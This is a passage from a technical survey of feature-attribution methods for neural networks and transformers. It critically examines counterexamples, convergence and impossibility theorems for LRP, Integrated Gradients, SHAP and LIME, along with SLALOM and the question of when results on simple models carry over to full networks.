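This one pair of networks is enough to refute the claim that AttnLRP's rule for products satisfies implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues had already found such a pair for older LRP rules by rearranging ReLU operations. It is hard to see why x₃ should count for twice as much as x₁ merely because the network multiplies by it last, even if one defends LRP as explaining the network and not just the function, so that different networks may deserve different explanations.

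The comparison with the leave-one-out scores is weaker evidence against LRP than it seems, because no method whose scores sum to the output could match them here. The output is 24, while the leave-one-out scores sum to 72. LRP scores sum to the output, and so do Integrated Gradients scores, which also fail to match the leave-one-out scores even though Integrated Gradients treats the three factors alike.

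You et al. then looked for the same effect in a trained model. They trained a small attention network without a softmax to classify MNIST images of handwritten digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. Without the softmax, attention is the matrix product QKᵀV of queries, keys and values, which a computer can evaluate as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). They built a network for each order using the same weights, so both networks computed the same function and had 85% accuracy.

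The AttnLRP scores for the two versions had an average correlation of 0.79, where an implementation-invariant method would have reached 1. Their correlation with the leave-one-out scores was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated Gradients, which is implementation-invariant, gave both versions identical scores, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores. So a method can satisfy implementation invariance and still predict poorly how removing a pixel changes the model's output.

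In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this regrouping. You et al. therefore write only that standard attention "may also" violate implementation invariance.

For softmax attention they ran a different experiment, using versions of BERT, a 12-layer transformer, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews from two datasets, SST and IMDB. They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, the version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants and sends relevance back only through the values. One measure was how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out scores. The other, here called the removal gap, compares the model's output when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first with its output when the highest-scoring ones are. A larger gap is better.

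| Method | SST: correlation | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agrees with the leave-one-out scores much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but hardly better on IMDB, and AttnLRP has a slightly larger removal gap on SST. On IMDB, the leave-one-out scores have less than half the removal gap of either LRP variant, so they are a questionable standard for judging the two variants. You et al. also acknowledge that masking a token may give the model an input unlike its training data.

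They attribute much of AttnLRP's error to the softmax step. Skipping that step in only the last six layers raised the correlation on SST from 0.22 to 0.55, while skipping it in only the first six raised it to just 0.29, which locates the problem in the later layers. This does not quite isolate the softmax, because CP-LRP leaves out both the softmax rule and the equal split between attention weights and values. The experiment also never compares two implementations of the same BERT, so it cannot show whether the bracketing problem occurs there.

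### Methods that fail on a linear model

No such gap arises when the simple model is linear, because a linear model is already a neural network. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, argue that an explanation method for neural networks should work reliably "in the limit of simplicity". They generated inputs with two features according to

x = y·(1, 0) + ε·(1, 1)

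where y is the quantity to predict and ε is noise that enters both features equally. They call the two terms the signal and the distractor. A linear model with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second feature from the first and recovers y exactly, so the second feature is a suppressor variable.

Kindermans and colleagues first considered DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, two methods that send a modified gradient back through an image classifier and often produce crisp outlines of objects. For a linear model, both return the weights, (1, −1), but the signal lies entirely in the first feature, in the direction (1, 0). If the distractor pointed along (1, 2) instead, the best weights would become (1, −½), so the explanation would change even though the signal had not. LRP also fails by their standard. At y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and LRP gives scores of 2.5 and −2, when the scores should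 be 0.5 and 0.

The weights still correctly describe what the model computes, as in the earlier examples of suppressor variables. This example refutes only the claim that these methods show which input pattern caused an activation, as DeConvNet was designed to do.

The failure depends on the data. If the noise has no structure, no choice of weights can cancel it, the smallest weights that solve the task point along the signal, and the failure disappears. To find out which kind of noise neurons in a real network receive, Kindermans and colleagues measured how well different directions captured the information in the input to every neuron in VGG16, a standard image classifier. A direction learned from the data captured more than the neuron's own weight vector did. They concluded that the network's neurons mostly receive structured noise, the case where the linear example applies.

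They then designed two new methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, to give the correct signal and attribution for linear models. Passing the linear test could not establish a general claim about these methods, even though failing it had refuted one about the old methods. PatternAttribution soon turned out to have a serious fault in deep networks.

### Explanations that ignore the last layer

The last layer of a classifier decides between the classes, so an explanation of the decision should change if someone replaces that layer's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test in 2018, and Guided BackProp failed it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many related methods fail it too, including PatternAttribution and several forms of LRP, and proved why some of them do.

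Their theorem concerns the z⁺ rule, which passes a neuron's relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. If three inputs contribute 3, 8 and −5 to a neuron, they receive 3/11, 8/11 and none of its relevance. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation BP and one version of LRP use this rule. For a given input, each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, so the explanation is the output relevance multiplied by the product of these matrices.

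Sixt and colleagues consider an endless sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃, … that approaches a limit. They assume that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other. Their theorem is that the product of all the matrices has rank one:

A₁A₂A₃⋯ = cγᵀ

Here c and γ are fixed vectors. Applied to any vector v, the product gives c multiplied by the number γᵀv, so the result always points along c. In a classifier, v comes from the layers nearest the output, so those layers can change only the explanation's scale, which software usually normalizes away before display.

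The proof is geometric. The columns of A₁ all lie in the positive quadrant and form a cone. Every column of A₁A₂ is a non-negative combination of them, so it lies inside the cone, and under the theorem's conditions the cone keeps shrinking until only one direction remains. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. Relevance that starts as (1, 0) for one class becomes (0.667, 0.333), then (0.556, 0.444), and after five layers (0.502, 0.498). Starting from (0, 1) for another class gives (0.498, 0.502), so the two explanations are almost the same.

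A real network has finitely many layers, so the theorem alone does not prove that any actual explanation is useless. Convergence is also slower in convolutional layers, which connect each unit only to a small patch of the image. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the convergence in a small network and in two widely used image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images for each network. They replaced the weights with random numbers from the last layer backward and compared the explanations before and after. They also fed random relevance vectors into a chosen layer and measured how similar the results became in earlier layers.

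Every method of this type that they tested, except DeepLIFT, converged toward a single direction. They used the z⁺ version of LRP to explain VGG-16's outputs for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture. With both maps scaled to between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371.

DeepLIFT, the exception, also supports the theory. It compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and passes the differences backward, keeping positive and negative contributions separate but letting them influence each other. By the argument above, removing this influence should make the method converge. Sixt and colleagues built that variant, and it converged.

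They could not prove convergence for PatternAttribution, but they observed it. Randomizing the last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of the whole explanation. The explanations were thus nearly independent of the layer that makes the decision, even though the method's designers had derived it to be correct for linear models.

The theorem covers only some versions of LRP. In networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic LRP rule equals gradient times input and does not converge. The rules in AttnLRP also keep negative contributions, so the theorem does not cover them. Some versions that keep negative contributions do converge in practice, however, including the one with the most common settings.

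*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that earlier theories of these methods describe known behaviour and predict nothing new. The altered DeepLIFT is a counterexample to the claim that they predict nothing new, at least for this theory. The paper also proposes that the attributions represent the input information used in the decision, not a score for each input. This may explain why the pictures look meaningful, but a picture that is the same for "cat" and "spaniel" still cannot show why the network chose one of them.

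### Impossibility theorems

A counterexample usually refutes a claim about one method. An impossibility theorem shows that for every method with certain properties, there is a model on which it fails at a stated task. How much such a theorem rules out depends on its assumptions about the models and the task.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near one input. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether increasing a certain figure would raise or lower their chance of approval. The theorem covers methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. This form of linearity requires that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would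 get alone.

Suppose a model f has a single feature, with x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Any complete method must give that feature the score f(1) − f(0). One such model is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. The feature scores 1 in both models, but a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second. Completeness fixes the score using only the outputs at 0 and 1, so the score does not show how the output changes near x = 1.

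Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any score and any behaviour near x, under two assumptions:

- The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of models must contain functions that behave in the specified way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now let the user choose any rule for turning scores into answers. Let p be the lowest probability, over all models that increase in the specified way, that the rule answers "increasing". Let q be the lowest probability, over all models that decrease in the specified way, that it answers "decreasing". Then

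p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves ½ + ½, and always answering "increasing" achieves 1 + 0, so both total 1. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total than guessing, but a test based on the gradient always detects whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes.

This is a worst-case result, and it rules out less than its title suggests. The second assumption fails for linear models, where these methods give correct answers. A user who knows more about the model than that it is a neural network may also do better than guessing. The scores still divide up the difference from the baseline as intended, which fits Sarpong and Commey's view that an attribution fails when someone uses it to answer a question it was not designed for. But people do use attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values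 near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival.

They suggest querying the model directly instead. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects the output. About 20,000 evaluations of the model would be enough to catch more than 90% of the cases that matter, with no false alarms.

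Another theorem, from *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025), concerns features that work only in combination. The paper considers the product of d features, each 0 or 1, at the input where all are 1. Removing one or more features lowers the output by 1. You, Qu and colleagues ask how closely these drops can be predicted by giving each feature a score and adding up the scores of the removed features. For two features, the product equals the minimum of the two, and the best surrogate described earlier is off by ⅓ for each of the three possible removals. No other scores give a smaller total error. For larger d, they express the smallest possible error as a linear program and bound it from below. The difficulty comes from how the function combines the features and would remain if they were statistically independent, although the paper describes them as correlated.

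They solved the program for 2 to 20 features and found that the total error grows roughly exponentially, which they state as a conjecture. Much of that growth comes from the increasing number of sets that can be removed. For 20 features, their fitted curve gives a total error of about 185,000 across more than a million sets, an average of about 0.18, compared with 0.33 for two features. But the errors are large for the removals that people are most likely to try. Giving each of the 20 features a score of 0.1 comes close to the minimum total error, yet it predicts a drop of 0.1 for removing one feature, when the real drop is 1.

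A single score for the whole group eliminates the error, and for a polynomial with m such groups, m scores are enough. So this theorem is an argument against scoring features one at a time, not against explanations in general. It applies to every method that produces one score per feature, whatever axioms the method satisfies.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. A ranking is faithful if it follows the model's scores, stable if it applies to every model that the training procedure might produce, and complete if it decides every pair of features. "Complete" does not mean here that scores sum to the output.

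Their key assumption is that two of these models give a pair of correlated features opposite orders. A lender's model might rely mainly on income after one training run and mainly on the ratio of debt to income after another. The proof takes a few lines. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. For features that are fully interchangeable, they argue that a symmetric training procedure produces each order half the time, though they concede that one step of the argument is informal.

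With these definitions, the conflict is between explaining one model and explaining all the models that training might have produced. The theorem allows a ranking to be faithful to the single model that a lender actually uses. Caraker and colleagues verified their framework in Lean, a program that checks proofs, but this cannot show that an explanation of one model ought to be stable. Their practical warning is still sound. They report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets, so an auditor who ranks correlated features from one training run should not expect the same order from the next run.

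Impossibility theorems are also worth checking in the original papers. Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarize the result of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that no explanation method can have both completeness and linearity; Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

### Whether the counterexamples are contrived

Someone who uses these methods can accept every proof above and still object that nobody trains a network to multiply three numbers. The worst case over all ReLU networks may be a function that training never produces. If so, the failures would not matter in practice.

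Explanation methods can also fail on simple functions. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse functions of a single variable of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, for a fixed n of at least 2, which are far too simple to satisfy the assumptions of their main theorem. They draw a from a standard normal distribution, set x = 1, and choose a baseline for which the average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. Any complete and linear method then gives a score with the opposite sign to the slope of f at x for between 25% and 50% of the functions. Failures are therefore common in this class, and finding them doesn't require an adversarial search. However, the proportion depends on the distribution of a and on the baseline, both of which Bilodeau and colleagues chose rather than took from a trained network.

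They therefore also tested trained networks, using five tabular datasets, such as credit applications and shellfish measurements, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained each network's output on 20 test examples. They tested whether the attribution for a feature revealed which direction of change raised the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to that feature. To find the true answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets.

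The results on tabular data are good evidence that the theorem describes a real weakness, since the methods it covers did poorly on ordinary trained networks where other methods succeeded. The image results are harder to interpret because gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, also performed close to chance. Something besides completeness and linearity must have contributed, perhaps the difficulty of predicting the effect of a single pixel.

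The objection is weakest against Sixt and colleagues, who observed the failure in two standard image classifiers, had a theorem that explained it for some of the methods, and correctly predicted which change to DeepLIFT would cause it. It is stronger against the product of three numbers. The bracketing effect did appear in a trained network, but the two sets of scores still largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.79, and the network had no softmax. The effect may also occur in a standard transformer, but these experiments did not measure it there.

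## What has been proved about a single attention layer

A single attention layer is simple enough to analyse exactly, but it still contains the softmax, which makes each word's weight depend on all the other words. Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for the gradients and LIME scores of such a layer in terms of its attention weights, so the three kinds of explanation can be compared term by term.

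### The model and a two-word example

The classifier uses only one query, q, from a special classification token. Its input has T_max positions. If a text is shorter, an "unknown" token fills each remaining position and receives attention like any other token. Each head averages the value vectors v_t, weighted by its attention weights α_t, and a linear map W_ℓ turns that average into a number. The classifier outputs the mean of these numbers over all heads and labels the review positive if the output is positive.

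With one head, write u_t for the number W_ℓv_t. The output is then

f = Σ_t α_t u_t

and u_t is the output the model would give if all the attention went to token t. Suppose a review consists of the words "superb film" and only these two words receive attention:

| | "film" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight α | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Output if it had all the attention, u | 0 | 5 |
| Attention times value, αu | 0 | 1 |
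| Leave-one-out score | −4 | +1 |

The output is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1. Attention ranks "film" first. Attention times value gives all the credit to "superb", as does LRP if it treats the attention weights as constants. If someone deletes "film", the softmax gives all the attention to "superb" and the output rises to 5, so the leave-one-out score of "film" is 1 − 5 = −4. Deleting "superb" lowers the output to 0, a score of +1. In general, deleting token i changes the output by

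f − f(without i) = α_i(u_i − f) / (1 − α_i)

A word with a value of zero can therefore have a large effect, because it takes attention away from other words. The size of the effect depends on how the word is removed. If a placeholder with u = 0 replaces "film" and receives as much attention as "superb", each gets half. The output is then 2.5, and the score of "film" is −1.5 instead of −4.

### The gradient formula

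Lopardo and colleagues' first theorem gives the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding e_t of token t. For one head it reads

∇f = α_t W_vᵀW_ℓᵀ + (α_t/√d)(u_t − f) W_kᵀq

where W_v and W_k are the maps that produce values and keys, and d is the dimension of the keys. With several heads, the gradient is the average of this expression over the heads.

The first term gives the effect of a change in the embedding on the output through the token's value vector. It is proportional to the attention the token receives, and its direction, W_vᵀW_ℓᵀ, is the same for every token.

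The second term describes the effect on attention. If the raw score of token t (its match with the query, before the softmax) rises slightly, its weight grows at the rate α_t(1 − α_t), and the weight of every other token s shrinks at the rate α_sα_t. Multiplying each token's value by the change in its weight and summing gives α_t(u_t − f). More attention to a token therefore raises the output if the token's value is above the current output and lowers it if the value is below. In the example, u_t − f is −1 for "film" and 4 for "superb".

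This formula holds exactly, without taking a limit, for every token except the classification token, whose embedding also determines q. Both terms contain α_t as a factor, which Lopardo and colleagues suggest partly explains why gradients correlate with attention weights. They caution that this may not hold in deeper models.

An exact formula for a score does not make the score faithful, as gradient times input illustrates. Taking the dot product of the gradient with e_t gives

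α_t u_t + α_t z_t(u_t − f)

where z_t = q·k_t/√d is the raw score. The softmax depends only on differences between raw scores, and attention of 0.8 and 0.2 requires a difference of ln 4, about 1.39. If the raw scores are 1.39 for "film" and 0 for "superb", gradient times input gives −1.11 and 1. Now take a second network in which every token's raw score is lower by 1.39. The softmax cancels the shift, so the two networks give the same output for every text, but gradient times input now gives 0 to "film" and −0.11 to "superb". The only word with a positive value has received a negative score.

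### The formula for LIME

LIME is harder to analyse because it summarizes the model's behaviour on many altered texts. For a text with d distinct words, it picks a number of words to remove, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, then picks the words at random and replaces them with the placeholder. Mardaoui and Garreau had already worked out what the coefficients of LIME's linear model converge to when LIME draws many samples, its weighting is broad and its penalty is weak. Lopardo and colleagues' second theorem evaluates that limit for the attention layer. For one head, the score of word j is approximately

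β_j ≈ (3/2)(α_j u_j − α_{h,j} u_{h,j})

Here u_{h,j} is the value of the placeholder at the position of word j, and α_{h,j} is the attention it would receive there if the whole text consisted of placeholders. Besides the conditions on LIME, the theorem assumes the following:

- Every word is a single token and occurs only once.
- The number of words, T, equals T_max^ε for some ε between 0 and 1. As the window grows, the text gets longer but fills a vanishing share of the window.
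- The value vectors never exceed a fixed size.
- The exponential of each raw score lies between two positive constants, so no token can attract more than a fixed multiple of another's attention.

Under these assumptions, attention spreads over the whole window, and every weight is of order 1/T_max. In the limit, no word can receive 80% of the attention, as "film" does in the example.

The theorem's stated precision is the larger of the two error terms in its proof, which are of order T_max^(−3/2) and T_max^(ε−2). Some electronic copies omit the minus sign from the theorem's exponent, but the permitted error would then grow with the window, making the formula useless. Since the scores are of order 1/T_max, the relative error is of order T/T_max whenever ε is above ½. For a review of 99 tokens in a window of 256, that ratio is 0.39, so this case is not close to the limit.

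Even with the minus sign restored, the theorem fails in two cases that are easy to check by hand. In one, every token, including the placeholder, has the value u = 1. The attention weights sum to one, so the output is always 1 and LIME gives every word a score of zero. But the formula gives (3/2)(α_j − α_{h,j}), which is of order 1/T_max for a word that attracts, for example, twice as much attention as the placeholder. The proof bounds the error at each position separately, then adds up T_max positions without allowing for the growth of the total. This step omits the competition for attention that produced the −4 for "film".

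In the other case, all raw scores are equal, so every position always receives attention of 1/T_max. The output is then an exactly linear function of which words remain, and LIME without a penalty recovers its coefficients, (u_j − u_{h,j})/T_max. The formula gives one and a half times that. The proof treats all numbers of removals as equally likely even after assuming that word j is still in the text, although a surviving word makes small numbers of removals more likely. Correcting both steps gives, to leading order,

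β_j ≈ α_j(u_j − f) − α_{h,j}(u_{h,j} − f)

This version gives the right answer in both cases. It also contains the same difference, u − f, as the gradient and leave-one-out formulas.

### The experimental check

Lopardo and colleagues trained the classifier on 20,000 film reviews and compared their formula with the official LIME software on 25,000 others, this time allowing repeated words. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of scores for each review averaged 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. They describe the match as very good.

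The paper does not report the same measure for the LIME scores, so the relative error is unknown. A plot of ten words from one negative review gives some sense of scale, with an axis from −1.5 to 1.0. That review has 71 distinct words. An error of 0.808 spread evenly over them would be about 0.1 per word, which is small for a word near either end of the axis but large for most others. If the error all fell on one word, it would be more than half the largest magnitude on the axis. Some of the error is sampling noise from LIME, since its scores vary between runs.

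A comparison like this can easily miss a wrong term. Words with strong sentiment may have values much larger than the output f, so the missing part of the formula would be small for them. In a review that fills two fifths of the window, other departures from the limit could partly offset the factor of 3/2. Testing simpler formulas on the same reviews, such as attention times value alone, would have helped show whether the theorem predicted LIME any better than they did.

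They also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads, which reached 82.22% accuracy. For one review, the correlation between LIME scores and the average attention weights in the first layer was −0.424. It rose to 0.672 when they used the absolute values of the LIME scores. They take this to suggest a significant relationship, but a single review is little evidence for one, and they have no formula for this model.

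### From formulas to a recommendation

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods such as gradients and LIME capture more useful insights than attention weights. Part of the case for this is very strong and needs no theorem about LIME. Reversing the sign of W_ℓ reverses every prediction but leaves all the attention weights unchanged.

A token can influence the output even when W_ℓv_t is zero. In the two-word example, "film" has this property, and deleting it changes the output from 1 to 5. Lopardo and colleagues are therefore also wrong to count it as an advantage of LIME that the attention weight α_t drops out of the formula in this case, on the grounds that the model has cancelled the token's influence at a later stage. Their argument is also inconsistent with their own gradient theorem, whose second term becomes −(α_t/√d)f W_kᵀq, which is generally not zero.

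The claim that post-hoc methods are more useful is also not a theorem. Proving it would require a definition of usefulness, or at least of faithfulness, and the formulas only describe what each method computes. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Lopardo and colleagues more cautiously said that the methods are very different from each other and that there is "no clear recommended choice".

### Whether a transformer can add

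Many attributions invite people to add them up, for example to predict the effect of removing several words. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that this is the wrong form of explanation for transformers. In an additive model, each token has a weight, which may depend on its position, and the output is the sum of the weights plus a constant:

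F = b + Σ_i w_i(t_i)

They prove that a certain kind of transformer cannot represent any such function, except constants and functions that depend only on the first token. Their transformer has residual connections and feed-forward layers, which the model of Lopardo and colleagues lacks.

The proof uses texts that repeat one token, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". With k copies, all raw scores are equal, so each copy receives attention of 1/k. The layer then averages k identical value vectors, which gives the same vector for every k. The residual connection adds the embedding of "perfect", which does not depend on k either. The output is therefore the same for every k, whereas an additive model that gives "perfect" a non-zero weight at position k must change its output when the k-th copy is added. After one layer, the vectors at all positions are still identical, so the argument can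 be repeated for any number of layers.

The theorem depends on the set-up having no positional embeddings, because these would make the copies differ. It also requires the function to be additive across texts of different lengths, because if all texts have the same length n, a layer with equal attention everywhere computes (1/n)Σu_t, which is additive.

Whether a one-layer model can add word weights also depends on how it treats unused positions. In the classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, placeholders fill the unused positions and receive attention, so equal attention gives every position a weight of 1/T_max whatever the length of the text. If the placeholder has the value zero and word j has the value T_max·w(j), the output is exactly the sum of the word weights. Two reasonable one-layer models of a transformer can therefore differ in whether they can add.

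The proof does not cover models like BERT either, which put a classification token in front of every text, so that no text consists of one repeated token. Leemann and colleagues treat this token as an ordinary one. But if a layer attends equally to it and to the n words after it, the layer can output Σw/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives the sum Σw. Only finitely many texts exist up to a given length, so a wide enough feed-forward layer can do this division exactly for all of them.

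For positional embeddings, Leemann and colleagues argue that a feed-forward layer in BERT, with 3,072 hidden units, is far too small to undo the softmax separately for every possible sequence drawn from about 30,000 different tokens. But a network that divides one number by another doesn't need to store an answer for each sequence. So the theorem leaves open whether standard transformers can represent sums, and the paper's experiments address the more practical question of whether training leads to such a solution.

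They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all with their usual positional embeddings, on artificial texts made of ten words. Each word had a fixed weight, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and the sum of the weights determined the log-odds of a positive label. When they then repeated the word "perfect", the outputs of the transformers stayed almost constant, while a fully connected ReLU network roughly followed the sum. In another test, a four-layer BERT gave these outputs:

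| Text | Output of BERT |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

An additive model that matches the first four outputs must give "perfect" a weight of 0 in the second position. It therefore predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT outputs 0.0.

These test texts are unlike the training data, though. The artificial texts averaged 15 words, and their length followed a binomial distribution in which a two-word text has a probability of about 4 in 10 million, so the models had almost certainly never seen one. The result is good evidence that these transformers did not learn the additive rule, but weaker evidence about how far from additive they are on texts of normal length.

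### SLALOM

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model that includes a softmax. The Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, gives each token two numbers, a value v and an importance s, and predicts

F = Σ_i α_i v(t_i), with α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j))

SLALOM gives each token a value and an importance. The value is the model's output when the token appears alone, and the importance determines how much weight the token gets relative to the others. Adding the same number to every importance doesn't change the output, so SLALOM requires the importances to have a fixed sum. A transformer can represent any SLALOM model.

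SLALOM also has the recovery property, which means that if a model is exactly a non-constant SLALOM, its outputs determine all its parameters. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens, 2|V| − 1 runs of the model are enough. The two-word example is a SLALOM, so three runs suffice. "Film" alone gives 0, "superb" alone gives 5, and the two together give 1. The attention share of "film" must be (1 − 5)/(0 − 5) = 0.8, and the difference in importance between the two words is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

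Like a proof that a method recovers the weights of a linear model, this guarantee applies only if the model already has the form of the explanation, and a real transformer does not. In SLALOM, a word has the same value and importance wherever it appears, so "not" cannot reverse the meaning of "good". Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases. They also found that using the minimal set of runs was numerically unstable, so in practice they fit SLALOM to thousands of altered texts.

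Their measurements on transformers are more informative about SLALOM's fidelity. On new texts from the artificial ten-word data, the mean squared error in predicting the output of a 12-layer BERT was 0.19 for SLALOM and 0.45 for a linear model. For a one-layer GPT-2, the errors were much closer, at 0.17 and 0.20. They also deleted up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in output. The version of SLALOM designed for fidelity had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, LRP.

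SLALOM had some advantages in that test. It uses two numbers per token where the other methods use one. It was also fitted to texts with up to five random deletions, which closely resemble the test, whereas LIME's samples are missing anywhere from one word to all of them. Fitting a linear model to the same deletions would show how much of the improvement comes from the softmax.

SLALOM's advantage also disappeared in ranking tokens. One test deleted the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how far the model's score fell, so larger values are better. Averaged over three models, SLALOM and SHAP were almost equal on film reviews (0.866 and 0.868), but SHAP was clearly ahead on restaurant reviews (0.854 against 0.687).

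Ranking tokens requires a single score, so the SLALOM paper combines the two numbers into v·exp(s), which it presents as proportional to the effect of slightly reducing a token's presence. The derivation contains a slip. The derivative is α_i(v_i − F), but the last step drops F even though it is multiplied by α_i, which differs between tokens. For "film" and "superb", the derivatives are −0.8 and 0.8, whereas the combined scores are proportional to 0 and 1. The combined score amounts to attention times value, and it misses the competition for attention that SLALOM was designed to capture.

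### Additive explanations of one prediction

The theorem of Leemann and colleagues does not rule out high-fidelity additive explanations of a single prediction, although they conclude from it that additive attributions cannot have high fidelity for transformers. A model that is not additive over all texts can still be nearly additive over small changes to one text, just as a straight line approximates x² well near any given point. The argument about repeated tokens also does not apply to LIME as Lopardo and colleagues describe it, because LIME then replaces words instead of deleting them, so the length never changes.

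For a one-head attention layer, the error can be calculated. Suppose someone deletes a set of words that together hold a share a of the attention. The output falls by

Σ α_i(u_i − f) / (1 − a)

where the sum runs over the deleted words. Apart from the factor 1/(1 − a), this is a sum of one score per word, so an additive explanation fails only to the extent that this factor varies between the deletions of interest.

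The scores of −4 for "film" and +1 for "superb" are exactly right when only one of the two words is deleted. When two words are deleted together, adding their leave-one-out scores gives 99% of the true effect if each word holds 1% of the attention, but only a third of it if each holds 40%. An additive explanation of such a layer can therefore be accurate when attention is spread over many words and only a few are removed, but badly wrong when a few words hold most of the attention.

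## When a result in a simple model carries over to a full network

Applying a lemma about a linear model or a single attention layer to a full transformer requires a further argument. Authors usually rely on one of four: that the simple model approximates the full network with a small error, that it contains the same mechanism, that experiments on full networks confirm the lemma's prediction, or that earlier theoretical work succeeded with the same simplification. Each argument has premises that the lemma does not prove, so the argument can fail even when the lemma is correct.

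### Approximations and limits

Of the four, only a bound on the error gives a proof about the full network. Suppose that the two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01 on the texts of interest, with or without a word removed. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two outputs, so the two models' scores differ by at most 0.02, which is accurate enough if the scores that matter are around 0.5. The same bound would prove nothing about gradients, which can differ greatly between nearly equal functions, so the bound must be on the quantity that the explanation uses.

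Many theorems concern a limit instead, such as infinitely wide layers, and don't bound the error at any realistic size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) defends such limits for neural networks by pointing to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and which describes real gases accurately. But someone still has to check how close the real system is to the limit. For example, a film review can be far too long for the limit behind Lopardo and colleagues' LIME formula.

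Errors can also grow with depth. Suppose that a simplification adds an error of at most ε at every layer, and that each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most K. After L layers, the error is at most

ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1))

With 24 layers, this is 24ε if K = 1 and about 44.5ε if K = 1.05. An error in the input can grow by a factor of 1.05²⁴, or about 3.2, by the time it reaches the output. The factor would be about 17,000 if K were 1.5 and 0.08 if K were 0.9.

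These values of K are invented, and the results are worst cases. Errors from different layers can partly cancel. With random signs and K = 1, their typical total would be about 4.9ε instead of 24ε. But an author who has measured a small error in one layer still needs to know something about K before claiming that the whole network's error is small.

Residual connections help limit how much errors grow across layers, because each block only adds to its input. Simon and colleagues explain that theorists who study infinitely deep residual networks have to shrink each layer's contribution as the number of layers grows, or the sum grows without bound. If they divide each contribution by the number of layers, L, the network amplifies errors by a factor of at most (1 + c/L)^L, where c measures how strongly an unshrunk contribution responds to errors. This factor never exceeds e^c, however deep the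 network. For c = 1.2, each of 24 layers amplifies errors by at most 5%, and even a thousand layers would amplify them by less than a factor of 3.33.

Theorists can also divide by the square root of L. The vectors then follow a random walk from layer to layer instead of changing smoothly. According to Simon and colleagues, transformers trained with the two scalings reach qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit is more important. Anyone stating a theorem about "infinitely deep transformers" therefore has to specify which limit they mean.

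A well-known limit in deep learning theory shows what can go wrong. Let θ₀ be a network's parameters before training. If they change only slightly, the network is close to

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where the gradient is taken with respect to the parameters. This function is linear in the parameters but can still be highly nonlinear in the input x. Its training on a least-squares task has an exact solution in terms of the neural tangent kernel, ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. With a standard choice of initial weights, real architectures converge to this linearized form as their layers become infinitely wide. Theorists can then predict how well these networks will perform on new data.

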